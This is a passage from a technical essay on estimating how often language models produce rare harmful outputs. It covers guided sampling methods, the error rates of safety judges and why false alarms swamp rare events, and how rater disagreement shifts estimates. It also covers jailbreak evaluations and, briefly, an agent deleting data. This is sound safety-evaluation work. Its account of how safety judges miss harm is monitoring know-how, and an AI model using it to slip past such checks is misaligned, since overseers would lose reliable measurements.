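| GPT-2 Small | 30 | 77,300,000 | 255 |
| GPT-2 Small | 50 | 92,400,000 | 1,103 |
| Gemma-2 | 10 | 135,000,000 | 1,445 |

Each 50-token estimate took about 37 minutes on one graphics processor, including training, compared with nearly 25 days for naive sampling. Across all tested lengths and rarities, the trained proposal needed fewer samples than naive sampling in 230 of 235 cases.

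These results depend on a signal that matches the event very closely. In a preliminary test of poorer matches, Yang and colleagues took a proposal trained for the token "connect" and used it for related events. The error was lowest when the event was "connect" alone, and it grew when other tokens also counted as the event or when the event required additional tokens. Nobody has measured how quickly accuracy falls for a harm with only a loosely related signal.

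A good signal is not enough if the search uses it badly. A form of sequential Monte Carlo used the same signal to repeatedly copy the most promising partial texts and drop the others. On ten targets with probabilities between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹, it was on average slightly less efficient than naive sampling, because the copying left too few distinct beginnings.

### When the score does define the event

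In the same study, the Profanity Classifier takes the traditional engineering form, in which failure means that a score crosses a threshold. It gives every token in the vocabulary a fixed weight β, adds up the weights in the output along with a constant b, and converts the total into a probability,

f(y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−total)).

The event occurs if f(y) exceeds a cut-off. A cut-off of 0.999 corresponds to a total of about 6.9, so an output with a total of 5.9 misses by about one unit. The program can also keep a running total while the model is writing.

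Training needs a signal that changes smoothly with the model's parameters, and a total over sampled tokens does not. The researchers therefore replaced each sampled token's weight with the average weight of all the tokens the model could have produced at that position. So even here, the guidance signal differs from the score, although the two are closely related.

With ten-token outputs and a cut-off of 0.999, the trained proposal met the same accuracy requirement with 64 samples on GPT-2 Small, compared with 34,858 for naive sampling. On Gemma-2, it needed 384 samples, compared with 47,311. These counts exclude training, which took longer than naive sampling on both models. On GPT-2 Small, training took 213 seconds, while drawing all 34,858 naive samples would take about 160. The events have probabilities just below one in 10,000, so they are too common for the method to save time. The reference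 values come from counting, so they are also less certain than those for tokens, with relative standard errors of 15% and 18%.

The reference values give some reason to doubt that the score measures profanity. With a cut-off of 0.5, the event's probability for GPT-2 Small is 5.0% for ten-token outputs and 3.0% for fifty-token outputs. A swear word in the first ten tokens remains in the longer output, so the probability that an output contains profanity cannot fall as outputs get longer. The event's probability probably falls because ordinary words have negative weights and can cancel out a swear word. The classifier therefore measures near misses precisely, but for an event that doesn't quite match the intended one.

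### Extreme values of a readability score

For some questions, the score is itself the quantity of interest. Dorman and colleagues, physicists at the University of Nottingham, ask how often a model trained on simple children's stories writes text that is very hard to read. They use the automated readability index,

4.71 × (characters / words) + 0.5 × (words / sentences) − 21.43,

which is about 1 for text suited to a five- or six-year-old and 14 for text at university level. This has real advantages over a yes-or-no event. Nobody has to choose a threshold in advance, every output provides some information, and the result is a whole distribution of scores instead of one probability.

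Their model, TinyStories-8M, continued a story about a rhinoceros for 100 tokens. To reach the hard-to-read tail, they sampled outputs with probability proportional to

p(y) · e^(b·s(y)),

where s is the readability score and b sets how strongly to favour high values. The sampler cuts the current story at a random point, lets the original model rewrite the rest, and compares scores. It always keeps a rewrite that scores higher, and keeps one that scores lower with probability e^(−b·drop). With b = 0.5, for example, a rewrite that scores two points lower survives 37% of the time. The researchers ran the sampler at ten strengths in each direction, then combined the samples and reweighted them to recover the original distribution.

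They compared this with 4.2 million stories sampled directly, using about 400 million generated tokens for each method. Direct sampling left many ranges of the tail empty. The biased samples filled them, which gave probability estimates orders of magnitude smaller than direct sampling could reach and covered scores well beyond those of the training stories. They did the same for the log-probability of the whole story, which measures how typical the story is for the model.

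The tail estimates have no independent reference, because direct sampling produces too few examples in the tail. As a check, the researchers compared results from the full runs with results from the first half of each run. In parts of the tail, the change was nearly as large as the estimate itself. They conclude that the tail values may still change substantially with longer runs but are probably of the right order of magnitude. That is reasonable for the regions the sampler visited, but the sampler may have missed some kinds of text entirely, as happened with the rarer targets in Yang and colleagues' Token Presence comparison, and this check would not reveal that.

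The extreme stories were also hard to read in a strange way. In one, a character's name begins "Trurururu", and the syllable then repeats more than fifty times. The index counts letters per word, so one such name can change the score of a whole story. A text of 40 four-letter words in five sentences scores 1.4. Replacing one word with a string of 110 letters raises the score to 13.9, close to university level. The index may rank ordinary prose well but fail on extreme texts, which are the ones that matter for a rare event.

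A separate event rule would exclude the nonsense names. A judge could decide whether a story is coherent but too difficult for a child, while the readability index still guided the search. Dorman and colleagues' framework allows this, although their own experiments used the same score for both purposes. For a yes-or-no property such as "unsafe", they advise guiding the search with a smoother stand-in, such as a count of words that suggest unsafe text. Their approach is therefore less opposed to Iterative Unalignment than the choice of events suggests.

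### Scoring a text before it is finished

Readability indices and toxicity classifiers are made for finished text, but a search requires choices before the text is finished. Liu and colleagues studied this problem in October 2026 with Weighted Ensemble, a method chemists and biologists have used since the 1990s to simulate events such as two proteins binding.

The program starts many outputs in parallel and gives them equal weights that add up to 1. At regular checkpoints, it sorts the partial texts into groups and gives each group roughly the same number of places. Suppose six of eight texts look ordinary and two look promising, and each has a weight of 1/8. Each group then gets four places, which the program fills by drawing with replacement from the group's current texts. This drops some ordinary texts and copies promising ones. Each group keeps its total weight and splits it equally,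 so each ordinary text now has a weight of 3/16 and each promising one 1/16. The original model then continues all eight texts. The estimate of the event's probability is the total weight of the final outputs that fall in the event.

This estimate is correct on average however the program groups texts, but the grouping determines how much the estimate varies between runs. Ideally, the program would group texts by g, the probability that the event will still occur. Because g is unavailable, Liu and colleagues look for something that separates texts with different values of g, even if it doesn't estimate g itself.

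The judge's own score can be misleading as a measure of near misses, because it measures how much harm the text already contains rather than how likely the text is to end in the event. Suppose someone asks how to make a poison, and one reply begins "Sure, here are the steps" while another begins "I'm sorry, but". Neither contains any instructions yet, so a judge of harmful content could reasonably score both at zero, although the first is far more likely to go on to give them. The score can also be too high, for example when a story opens with a villain's insult but goes on to teach kindness.

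At the early checkpoints, when there is too little text to judge, the program groups texts by the model's internal activations. Earlier research found that these activations carry information about whether the final answer will be safe. The grouping needs no training because a standard clustering algorithm puts texts with similar activations together. The program switches to the score once there is enough text.

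They tested this on stories from TinyStories-33M, using a toxicity classifier to identify toxic ones. The table shows results for an opening in which a girl finds a strange cabinet, averaged over 40 runs of 14,336 samples. The reference probability is 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. An efficiency of 2 means that the method needs half as many samples as naive sampling for the same precision.

| Grouping | Average estimate | Relative error | Spread of single runs | Efficiency |
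|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's score throughout | 1.86 × 10⁻⁵ | 49.7% | 4.79 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.38 |
| Random | 2.14 × 10⁻⁵ | 72.8% | 7.00 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.18 |
| Layer 4, all tokens, then score | 1.29 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.2% | 2.00 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.16 |
| Layer 3 and last layer, newest token, then score | 1.25 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0% | 2.07 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.02 |
| Layer 3, newest token, then score | 1.19 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.3% | 2.93 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.01 |

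The relative errors are not decisive, and an error of 1.0% is partly luck. The reference comes from about a million ordinary samples, only about 13 of which were toxic stories, so it is uncertain by about 28%. With the judge's score alone, single runs vary so much that even the average of 40 has a standard error of about 8 × 10⁻⁶, which is more than its distance from the reference.

The spread of single runs is better evidence. When guided only by the judge's score, Weighted Ensemble did worse than naive sampling, and the best activations made it about twice as efficient. Random grouping is unbiased, but 91% of its runs returned zero, so being unbiased guarantees little about a single run.

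Results elsewhere were mixed. On the rhinoceros opening, the judge's score alone came within 0.6% of the reference, while three versions that used activations missed by 2.0% to 14.4%. But on harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, starting with activations at least halved the error in all three categories in Liu and colleagues' main results. For requests about illegal goods, the error fell from 61.2% to 25.6%. These errors are averages over only five runs each, and the events are fairly common, with probabilities from 0.25% to 3.8%.

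Activations therefore seem useful as an early guide, though how much they help is uncertain. Only someone who can see inside the model can use them. An outside tester of a commercial system would have to group texts by the judge's score or by embeddings from a separate model, which Liu and colleagues suggested but did not test.

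## How far can judge errors move the estimated probability?

Even a well-guided search estimates the probability of the judged event (the set of outputs that the judge flags), not the probability of the intended event. We can describe the judge's errors by its sensitivity, s, which is the share of truly harmful outputs that it flags, and its false positive rate, f, which is the share of harmless outputs that it flags.

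If harmful outputs have probability p, the model produces a harmful output that the judge flags with probability s·p, and a harmless output that the judge flags with probability f·(1 − p). Adding the two gives

P[flagged] = s·p + f·(1 − p).

Suppose the true probability p is 10⁻⁶ and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 10⁻³. Among a billion outputs, 1,000 are harmful. The judge flags 900 of these, along with about a million harmless outputs. The flagged rate is about 10⁻³, a thousand times p, and about one flagged output in 1,100 is harmful.

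For a common harm, the same judge would be good enough for most purposes.

| True probability | Flagged rate | Flagged rate ÷ true probability | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹ | 9.09 × 10⁻² | 0.91 | 99% |
| 10⁻³ | 1.90 × 10⁻³ | 1.9 | 47% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1.0009 × 10⁻³ | 1,001 | 0.09% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1.0000 × 10⁻³ | 1,000,000 | 0.00009% |

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the two kinds of error cancel when the true probability is f/(f + 1 − s), about 1% for this judge. The flagged rate overestimates the probability of rarer events and underestimates the probability of more common ones.

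In the last two rows, one model is a thousand times safer than the other, but their flagged rates differ by less than 0.1%. Telling them apart by counting flags would take roughly ten billion outputs from each model and would work only if the judge's false positive rate were the same for both.

The same thing happens in other searches for rare items. *How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?* (2026) cites the example of a classifier that looks for texts in a rare language among 100 billion web documents. It finds 9,900 of the 10,000 real ones, but its false positive rate of 0.01% adds 10 million wrong ones.

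### Why false alarms usually matter more than misses

For a rare event, the flagged rate divided by p is very nearly

s + f/p.

Real failures contribute 0.5 to the ratio of estimated to true probability if the judge misses half of all harm, and 0.1 if it misses 90%. False alarms contribute f/p, where f is the rate at which the judge flags harmless outputs and p is the true probability. For a fixed f, this term grows without limit as the event gets rarer. Real failures outnumber false alarms among the flags only if f is smaller than s·p, where s is the share of harm the judge catches. For a one-in-a-million event, the judge must therefore wrongly flag fewer than one in a million harmless outputs.

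A judge whose mistakes on a benchmark are mostly missed violations can still produce mostly false alarms when violations are rare. In *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests models' replies for human rights violations, three of the judges made more misses than false alarms, in one case by about twenty to one. That ratio depends on what share of the benchmark's replies are violations. If half are, and a judge misses 20% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, its misses outnumber its false alarms by twenty to one. If the same judge read outputs of which one in a million was a violation, its false alarms would outnumber its misses by 50,000 to one.

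Misses can still be serious, because sensitivity is an average over different kinds of harm. If nine out of ten harmful outputs are of a kind that the judge never recognises, and it catches 99% of the others, its sensitivity is about 0.1. But if its developers validated it only on the kind it recognises, they would report 0.99, and checking the flagged outputs would not reveal the harmful outputs it misses.

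Two studies show signs of such blind spots. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that every judge tested rated fewer than 10% of queries about violence as safe, but rated most queries in a less explicit category of misuse as safe. The judges were rating queries, not replies, and some of the milder queries may have been harmless. In *UDHRBench*, one judge's safety filter refused to assess violating cases more often than other cases. If researchers count a missing verdict as "no failure", the estimate will miss some of the outputs they most want to find.

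### Subtracting the false alarms

Anyone who knows s and f can undo both errors. Rogan and Gladen worked out how for medical tests in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), where they showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who are ill. Subtracting f from both sides of the equation above gives P[flagged] − f = (s − f)·p, so

p = (P[flagged] − f) / (s − f).

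In the example this is (0.001000899 − 0.001)/(0.9 − 0.001), which is exactly 10⁻⁶.

Researchers have to estimate s and f by comparing the judge's labels with people's on a sample of outputs, and the corrected estimate can depend heavily on a few cases. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to 225 pregnant participants in an East African health survey, 12 of whom (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. A separate study of the test had found a sensitivity of 94.1% and one false positive among 32 people without HIV. The corrected estimate is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. It would have been 5.7% if the separate study had found no false positives and −1.0% if it had found two. *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* (Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos, 2020) notes that the formula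 often gives negative estimates.

For a rare event, the subtraction removes almost the whole flagged rate, so even a small percentage error in f can be larger than what remains. If the measured f in the example were 10% too low, the corrected estimate would be 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, or 112 times the true value. If it were 10% too high, the estimate would be about −1.1 × 10⁻⁴. By contrast, a 10% error in s changes the estimate by only about 10%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for a related estimator, a small error in s causes p/(1 − p) times as much bias as an equal error in f. In this example, that ratio is about one millionth.

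To get p right to within about 10%, we need to know f to within 10⁻⁷. With m labelled harmless outputs, the standard error of the measured rate is √(f(1 − f)/m). Setting this equal to 10⁻⁷ gives

m ≈ 10⁻³ / 10⁻¹⁴ = 10¹¹.

A thousand people working full time would take about 140 years to label the outputs at ten seconds each. The judge would also have to read about 10¹¹ more outputs to measure the flagged rate as precisely.

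### Newer corrections have the same limit

Lee and colleagues adapt the formula to language model judges and add a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in s and f. The method works well for common events. In simulations of a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.3, using 1,000 judged outputs and 200 human labels, the intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time.

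They also work out when this approach is more precise than having people label the same number of ordinary outputs and count the failures. For a rare failure and a sensitivity of 0.9, f must be below about 0.72p, which is 7 × 10⁻⁷ in the example. The judge's actual f is about 1,400 times higher.

Other methods combine human and judge labels differently. Prediction-powered inference, for example, takes the flagged rate and adds the average difference between human and judge labels on a sample that has both. Shen and colleagues give a formula for the best precision these methods can reach with large samples. Even unlimited judge verdicts can reduce the variance of an estimate based on human labels alone by at most a fraction ρ², the squared correlation between the two sets of labels. In the example, ρ² is about 0.0008, so using the judge would reduce the number of human labels needed by less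 than 0.1%.

Shen and colleagues' own method restricts s and f to plausible ranges estimated from the human labels. It lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9%, and by up to about 30% when they estimated the error rates separately for different levels of judge confidence. These gains are worthwhile in an ordinary evaluation, but estimating the probability of rare events would require an improvement of several orders of magnitude.

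Certifying that a model is safe enough is just as hard. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of whether a model's failure rate is below a chosen limit. The test becomes stricter when human labels are scarce. Suppose the limit is 10⁻⁶ and people have labelled 10,000 harmless outputs. With the judge in the example, a model passes at the usual 5% significance level only if the judge flags its outputs at a rate below about 4.8 × 10⁻⁴. But the judge flags harmless outputs at a rate of 10⁻³, so even a model that never did any harm would fail. The test is meant for much more common failures, and one of the paper's illustrations uses a limit of 25%.

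All of these methods also need error rates that apply to the model under test. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured s − f for judges that marked exam answers from two models as correct or incorrect. For the judge Gemma 4 31B, s − f was 0.64 on one model's answers and 0.67 on the other's in mathematics, but 0.18 and 0.53 in biology. In one comparison, using the same error rates for both models made the better model look worse, and the confidence interval excluded the right answer. For rare events, a much smaller difference in error rates would be enough to mislead. If f is 1.0 × 10⁻³ for one model and 1.1 × 10⁻³ for another, using the first value for both adds an error about a hundred times the probability in the example.

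### Checking only what the judge flags

People can instead read only the flagged outputs and throw out the false alarms. The rate of confirmed failures then estimates s·p, which in the example is 9 × 10⁻⁷, or 10% below p. Estimating this rate to within about 10% requires 100 confirmed failures. Finding them would take about 111 million outputs, but people would have to read only 111,000.

| Method | Quantity estimated | Human labels needed for about 10% precision |
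|---|---|---|
| Label ordinary outputs and count failures | p | 100 million |
| Measure f separately and subtract it | p | 100 billion |
| Combine human labels with unlimited judge verdicts | p | 99.9 million |
| Check only flagged outputs | s·p | 111,000 |

Importance sampling could reduce the last figure much further, because a good proposal distribution makes real failures a larger share of the flagged outputs. Each confirmed failure then counts with its usual importance weight.

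When there are too many flags to check them all, people can check a sample and multiply the flagged rate by the share that are real, called the judge's precision. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) uses this method to correct jailbreak success rates, and in one case the jailbreak that ranked first before the correction ranked last after it. But precision depends on how common the harm is, so a figure measured on one model doesn't apply to another. The judge in the example has a precision of 47% for a model with p = 10⁻³. Using that figure for the model with p = 10⁻⁶ would give an estimate about 470 times too high.

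Checking the flagged outputs can't reveal harm that the judge missed. Finding it requires reading unflagged outputs, and even if 10,000 of them contain no harm, the rate of missed harm among unflagged outputs could still be 3 × 10⁻⁴, which is 300 times p.

A second judge can help estimate the first judge's sensitivity. Walter's *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity* discusses medical studies in which people take two tests and doctors confirm the diagnosis only for those with at least one positive result. Suppose people confirm 100 failures flagged by a second judge, and the first judge had flagged 90 of them. The first judge's sensitivity is about 0.9 if the two judges make their mistakes independently, but lower if both miss the same kinds of harm.

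### What happens when the model, the attack or the subject changes?

*A Coin Flip for Safety* is the largest recent test of safety judges against human labels. The researchers sent 100 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark to four open-weight models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, both directly and with four kinds of jailbreak. They kept only the replies that the small StrongREJECT judge, which Angell and colleagues also used, scored above 0.5. People then graded 6,642 of these replies from 1 to 5 for how far the model complied, with 3 or more counting as harmful. The researchers reviewed 90 of the hired labellers' assignments and agreed with 95% of the verdicts.

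Only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged replies, or 22%, were harmful. (The paper attaches its two percentages to the wrong counts, as its description of the grades shows.)

The researchers then tested four other judges on 2,746 of these replies. Half of the replies for each combination of model and attack were harmful, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The judges' average accuracy was little better, though the paper reports it as 53% in one place and 57% in another. Accuracy also depended on which model had written the reply. On replies to direct requests, HarmBench's own judge was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of the time for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma.

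A different threshold would not have helped much, because the judge, JailJudge, did little to separate harmful replies from harmless ones. On Llama-3.1-8B's replies, the chance that it scored a random harmful reply higher than a random harmless one ranged from 48% to 64% depending on the attack, compared with 50% for a judge that guesses.

Accuracy also depended on the subject. It rose to an average of 70% on the 41 requests that were easiest to judge, but the researchers chose those requests using the same labels, so the figure would probably be lower on new replies. The judges also tended to make the same mistakes. One of them was right only 17% of the time when the other three were all wrong. Combining several judges therefore removes fewer errors than it would if their mistakes were independent, and a sensitivity estimated from two judges is likely to be too high.

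A judge's error rates can also change when only the model's circumstances do. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared office assistants with and without a memory of earlier messages. On 855 pairs of replies that people had also labelled, the judge wrongly flagged 35 of 772 harmless replies without memory (4.5%) and 112 of 678 with it (16.5%). It missed 4 of 83 violations without memory and 2 of 177 with it. Memory therefore added 94 violations by the human labels but 173 by the judge's verdicts. The paper argues that these errors cannot explain the rise in violations over time, because they do not depend on how much memory has built up. That may be right, but the errors would still exaggerate memory's effect in a simple comparison of raw verdicts with and without it.

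False positive rates also differ widely between judges. *AICompanionBench* (2026) tested 20 judge models on conversations between people and AI companions. Their false positive rates on the harmless conversations ranged from 3% to 90%, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 23% and GPT-5.4 at 26%. In *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a study of 35,508 replies from a Chinese safety benchmark, one judge flagged 68.9% of the safe replies. When the researchers transformed the original queries, judges disagreed with the reference labels more often in 45 of 49 combinations of judge and subject.

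### Do difficult test sets exaggerate the false alarms?

If f were 3%, let alone 90%, any flagged rate below f would be uninformative. But most of these figures come from material that is hard to judge, while a well-trained model answers most harmful requests with plain refusals, which may be much easier to recognise.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* includes only replies that one judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful, rightly or wrongly. The researchers left out unflagged replies because labelling them would have used up the budget on obvious refusals. The paper's accuracy figures therefore describe how judges perform on flagged replies. They can't be used to estimate f for a model's ordinary output, and they give no information about harmful replies that StrongREJECT missed.

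Other studies show how much the measured agreement between judges and humans depends on the choice of cases. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) deliberately included many replies on which automatic judges disagreed. Two judges matched the human verdict on 103 and 102 of the 132 clear cases (78% and 77%). In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), a judge and a human annotator agreed more closely when labelling 185 replies for unsafe compliance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. However, 185 replies are too few to detect a false positive rate of one in a thousand.

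There is also some evidence that refusals are easier to judge. In *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026), three additional judges agreed with the main judge on 85% to 91% of replies when deciding whether a model had complied with a harmful request. When deciding whether a model had refused a harmless one, they agreed with a different judge on 94% to 95%. But judges can agree and still be wrong, and even a 5% disagreement rate is much larger than the probabilities being estimated.

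Even when people agree on what counts, some apparent false alarms may be errors in the reference labels. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) planted false claims to test judges that look for factual errors. People then reviewed 25 answers that a judge had flagged even though they avoided the planted claim. In 22 of these, the judge had found a different, genuine error, and none of the 25 was clearly a false alarm.

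Easy refusals can make the judge's overall false positive rate, f, much lower than its rate on a validation set. Suppose that 99.9% of a model's harmless replies are plain refusals, of which the judge wrongly flags one in ten million. The other 0.1% are partial or confusing answers, of which it wrongly flags 10%. The overall f is then about 10⁻⁴. A validation set with equal numbers of each type would give 5%, which is 500 times too high. But even 10⁻⁴ is a hundred times the probability in the example, and nearly all of it comes from the partial or confusing answers.

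Researchers in other fields correct each part of such mixtures separately. *From Alarms to Probabilities*, a study of vibration alarms in industrial machines, reports a 57.9% false positive rate for human reviewers on especially hard cases. The researchers assumed rates of 5% to 10% for groups of easier alarms and corrected each group on its own.

Angell and colleagues' results allow a rough check for language models. Olmo-3-7B replied to each request 10,000 times, and their judge flagged at least one reply for only 17.9% of the requests. A false positive rate of 10⁻⁴ on every request would have produced at least one flag for 63% of them, even if no reply was harmful. If the rate was the same for every request, it can't have been much above 2 × 10⁻⁵. This strongly supports the objection, at least for one judge and a model that nearly always refuses. But a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ would still make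 the flagged rate for a one-in-a-million event about twenty times too high, so the results don't show that the judge is good enough for events that rare.

To measure f directly, researchers could run the judge on three million ordinary outputs from the model under test and have people check only the flagged ones, since nearly every flag is a false alarm when harm is this rare. At an f of 10⁻³, people would have about 3,000 outputs to check. If the judge flagged none, f would be below 10⁻⁶ with 95% confidence. Reporting the results separately for plain refusals and partial answers would show where the false alarms come from, and repeating the measurement for each model would show whether the rates differ between models. These measurements would not make f precise enough to subtract, but subtraction would be unnecessary if f turned out to be far below s·p.

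## What if people disagree about what counts as the event?

Calculating a judge's sensitivity and false positive rate requires assuming that every output either is or isn't harmful, so that each verdict is either right or wrong. Sometimes that assumption holds, as when a model gives complete, working instructions in Zulu for making a poison and the judge passes the reply because it reads Zulu badly. The judge has made an error, which anyone who translates the reply can correct.

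Other disputes remain even when everyone knows the facts. Suppose someone asks how to make a toxic gas at home. The reply names the right ingredients, gives a procedure that would not work, and ends with a warning. Careful people could apply any of these rules:

| The reply counts as a failure if | Verdict |
|---|---|
| the model tries to answer instead of refusing | yes |
| the instructions would work if someone followed them | no |
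| it contains true information that brings the person closer to making the gas | yes |
| it helps more than a few minutes of searching the web | probably not |

People can read a reply correctly and still disagree about whether it counts as the event, because the written definition is ambiguous. For example, "gives instructions for making a toxic gas" leaves open whether the instructions have to work. If they don't work, the judge's error rates are undefined for that kind of reply, since there is no agreed verdict to compare the judge's verdict with.

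One way to tell the two apart is to check whether the disagreement disappears once people share what they know. If a chemist explains that the procedure doesn't work, someone who flagged the reply under the second rule because they believed it did will withdraw the flag, but someone who flagged it under the third rule will keep theirs.

Ordinary labelling makes raters, the people who label outputs, choose yes or no. When two raters disagree, their labels don't show whether each was certain or each picked almost at random. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) compares this forced choice with a scheme in which raters may select both answers if they find both reasonable.

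### How often people disagree

In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026), two people judged whether 1,050 replies from seven models complied with a malicious intent. They agreed on 92.6% of the replies, but one flagged 161 as complying and the other flagged 103. These figures imply that both people flagged 93 replies and only one flagged another 78, so they disagreed about nearly half of the 171 replies that either flagged. The same person said yes in 68 of the 78 disagreements, which looks more like a difference in standards than random slips.

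*DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026), a study of harms to disabled people, found more disagreement. Its four raters had lived experience of disability. Two of them labelled each of 525 replies, and they disagreed on 143. Cohen's kappa averaged 0.31, with the highest agreement on physical harm and stereotyping and the lowest on pity, at 0.09. Raters can more easily agree that a blind person shouldn't touch a hot pan to check an egg than on when sympathy becomes pity. When the raters scored the prompts, each gave the highest scores to the categories closest to their own disability, so carelessness probably doesn't explain all of the disagreement.

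The percentages below follow from the two studies' counts.

| Study | Both raters flag | Average for one rater | At least one flags | Last figure ÷ first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra and colleagues | 8.9% | 12.6% | 16.3% | 1.8 |
| Kim and colleagues | 12.8% | 26.4% | 40.0% | 3.1 |

The overlap between two raters' flags is more useful for rare events than the usual measures of agreement. If two people each flag ten outputs in a million, and never the same one, they still agree on 99.998% of outputs. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would reveal this problem. But *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* points out that such statistics can be low or unstable when one label dominates, even if raters match on most items.

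Agreement also depends on the material. In *SalamahBench* (2026), an Arabic safety benchmark, two people agreed on the harmfulness of 94.4% of 500 prompts, with a kappa of 0.82. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), kappa was only 0.55, but the researchers had picked prompts that a strong safety classifier got wrong. Both studies labeled prompts, and replies may be harder to label. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) reports agreement on replies using Krippendorff's alpha, a similar statistic for any number of raters. Alpha was 0.80 overall and ranged from 0.53 for Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 0.82 for GPT-4o.

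*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) interprets differences of this kind as real ambiguity in some models' outputs, not noise or rater mistakes. That is plausible, but alpha alone can't establish it, because it also falls when nearly all of a model's outputs get the same rating. *SALSA* (2026), which tests a way of generating jailbreaks, gives a more specific reason for disagreement. Its four raters agreed least about how harmful the replies to an older attack were, which the paper attributes to replies that engage only partly with the request, as the toxic gas reply does.

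### Why borderline outputs matter most in the tail

Suppose a model gives a clearly harmful reply with probability 10⁻⁷ and an ambiguous one with probability 10⁻⁵. If only clearly harmful replies count as the event, its probability is 10⁻⁷. If ambiguous replies count too, it is 1.01 × 10⁻⁵, which is 101 times higher. If each kind of reply had a probability of 5%, including the ambiguous ones would only double the probability of the event.

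For rare harms, ambiguous outputs may often outnumber clear ones, though they don't have to. A model trained to refuse might give a vague or half-right answer far more often than a complete one. Liu and colleagues' toxicity scores provide some evidence for this. Lowering the cut-off from 5 to 3 made the event 6.6 times as likely, so the milder stories, which score between 3 and 5, make up 85% of the wider event. However, a classifier produced those scores, and some people might find a story that scores 4 plainly toxic.

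A lenient estimate can then hide changes in the outputs people fear most. In the example, training that eliminated every clearly harmful reply would lower the lenient figure by only 1%. Training that halved the number of half-answers would lower it by almost 50%, even if complete answers stayed as common as before.

### Votes, shares and ranges

Suppose all qualified people would flag the clear failures, 40% would flag each ambiguous reply, and none would flag anything else. If researchers pick raters at random for each reply, the probability of the event depends on the rule for combining the raters' answers and, for most rules, on the number of raters.

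| Rule | 3 raters | 11 raters | 101 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| All say yes | 7.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Most say yes | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Share who say yes | 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| At least one says yes | 7.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

Majority voting works well for correcting rater errors. If three raters each independently misjudge 5% of clear cases, the majority misjudges only 0.7%. But it handles ambiguous cases badly. In the table, going from 3 raters to 101 lowers the estimate by a factor of 12, although neither the model nor anyone's opinion has changed. And if 60% of people considered the ambiguous replies failures instead of 40%, the estimate from a very large panel would be 1.01 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁷.

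The result also depends on who votes. In *DICES Dataset* (2023), a collection of safety ratings for chatbot conversations, experts' labels differed from the majority vote of a diverse crowd on 34% of the examples. In a small panel, one person can have a lot of influence. Kim and colleagues had a fifth person settle the 143 disputed replies, which amounts to a majority vote of three with the same third voter every time. That person's vote decided 57 of the 124 replies that finally counted as harmful. But disagreement about individual replies doesn't always change how models rank. The three models Kim and colleagues tested came out in the same order whether they settled the disputed replies or left them out.

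Researchers can avoid the dependence on panel size by using the share of raters who say yes as a fractional verdict. The average verdict is the probability that a randomly chosen person would call a randomly chosen output a failure, and one rater per output is enough to estimate it without bias. Researchers still have to decide which people to choose from, such as a system's users or specialists in the subject. As with a judge that answers at random, another drawback is that an average of 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ could come entirely from clear failures or, as here, almost entirely from disputed ones.

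Reporting two probabilities separates these. The inner probability covers outputs that all raters flag, and the outer probability covers outputs that at least one rater flags. In the example, they are close to 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁵ for a large panel. If the highest acceptable probability is 10⁻⁴, the model passes under any of the raters' definitions, and nobody needs to resolve the dispute. If it is 10⁻⁶, whether the model passes depends on the definition, and more sampling won't settle that. Hall and Lawry similarly reported an interval for the sea dike because their evidence didn't determine which conditions counted as failure.

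However, the pair is very sensitive to raters' mistakes. If each of 11 raters wrongly flags one harmless output in a thousand, about 1.1% of harmless outputs get at least one flag, which is about a thousand times the outer probability. If each rater overlooks 5% of clear failures, only 57% of those failures get all 11 flags. Raters therefore need to discuss the facts and correct their mistakes before anyone counts the flags.

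A more robust version replaces "all" and "any" with two written rules. For the toxic gas, the inner rule might require a complete procedure that works, while the outer rule might count any true information that helps. Adding raters then means each rule is applied more reliably, without moving the two rules further apart.

### Using a recorded consequence as the event

Some ambiguity disappears if the event is something that happened rather than an opinion about a text. In an example from Yang and colleagues, an agent's tool calls delete important data. A program can restore the same files before every run and compare them afterwards, and careful people will agree on whether a file is missing.

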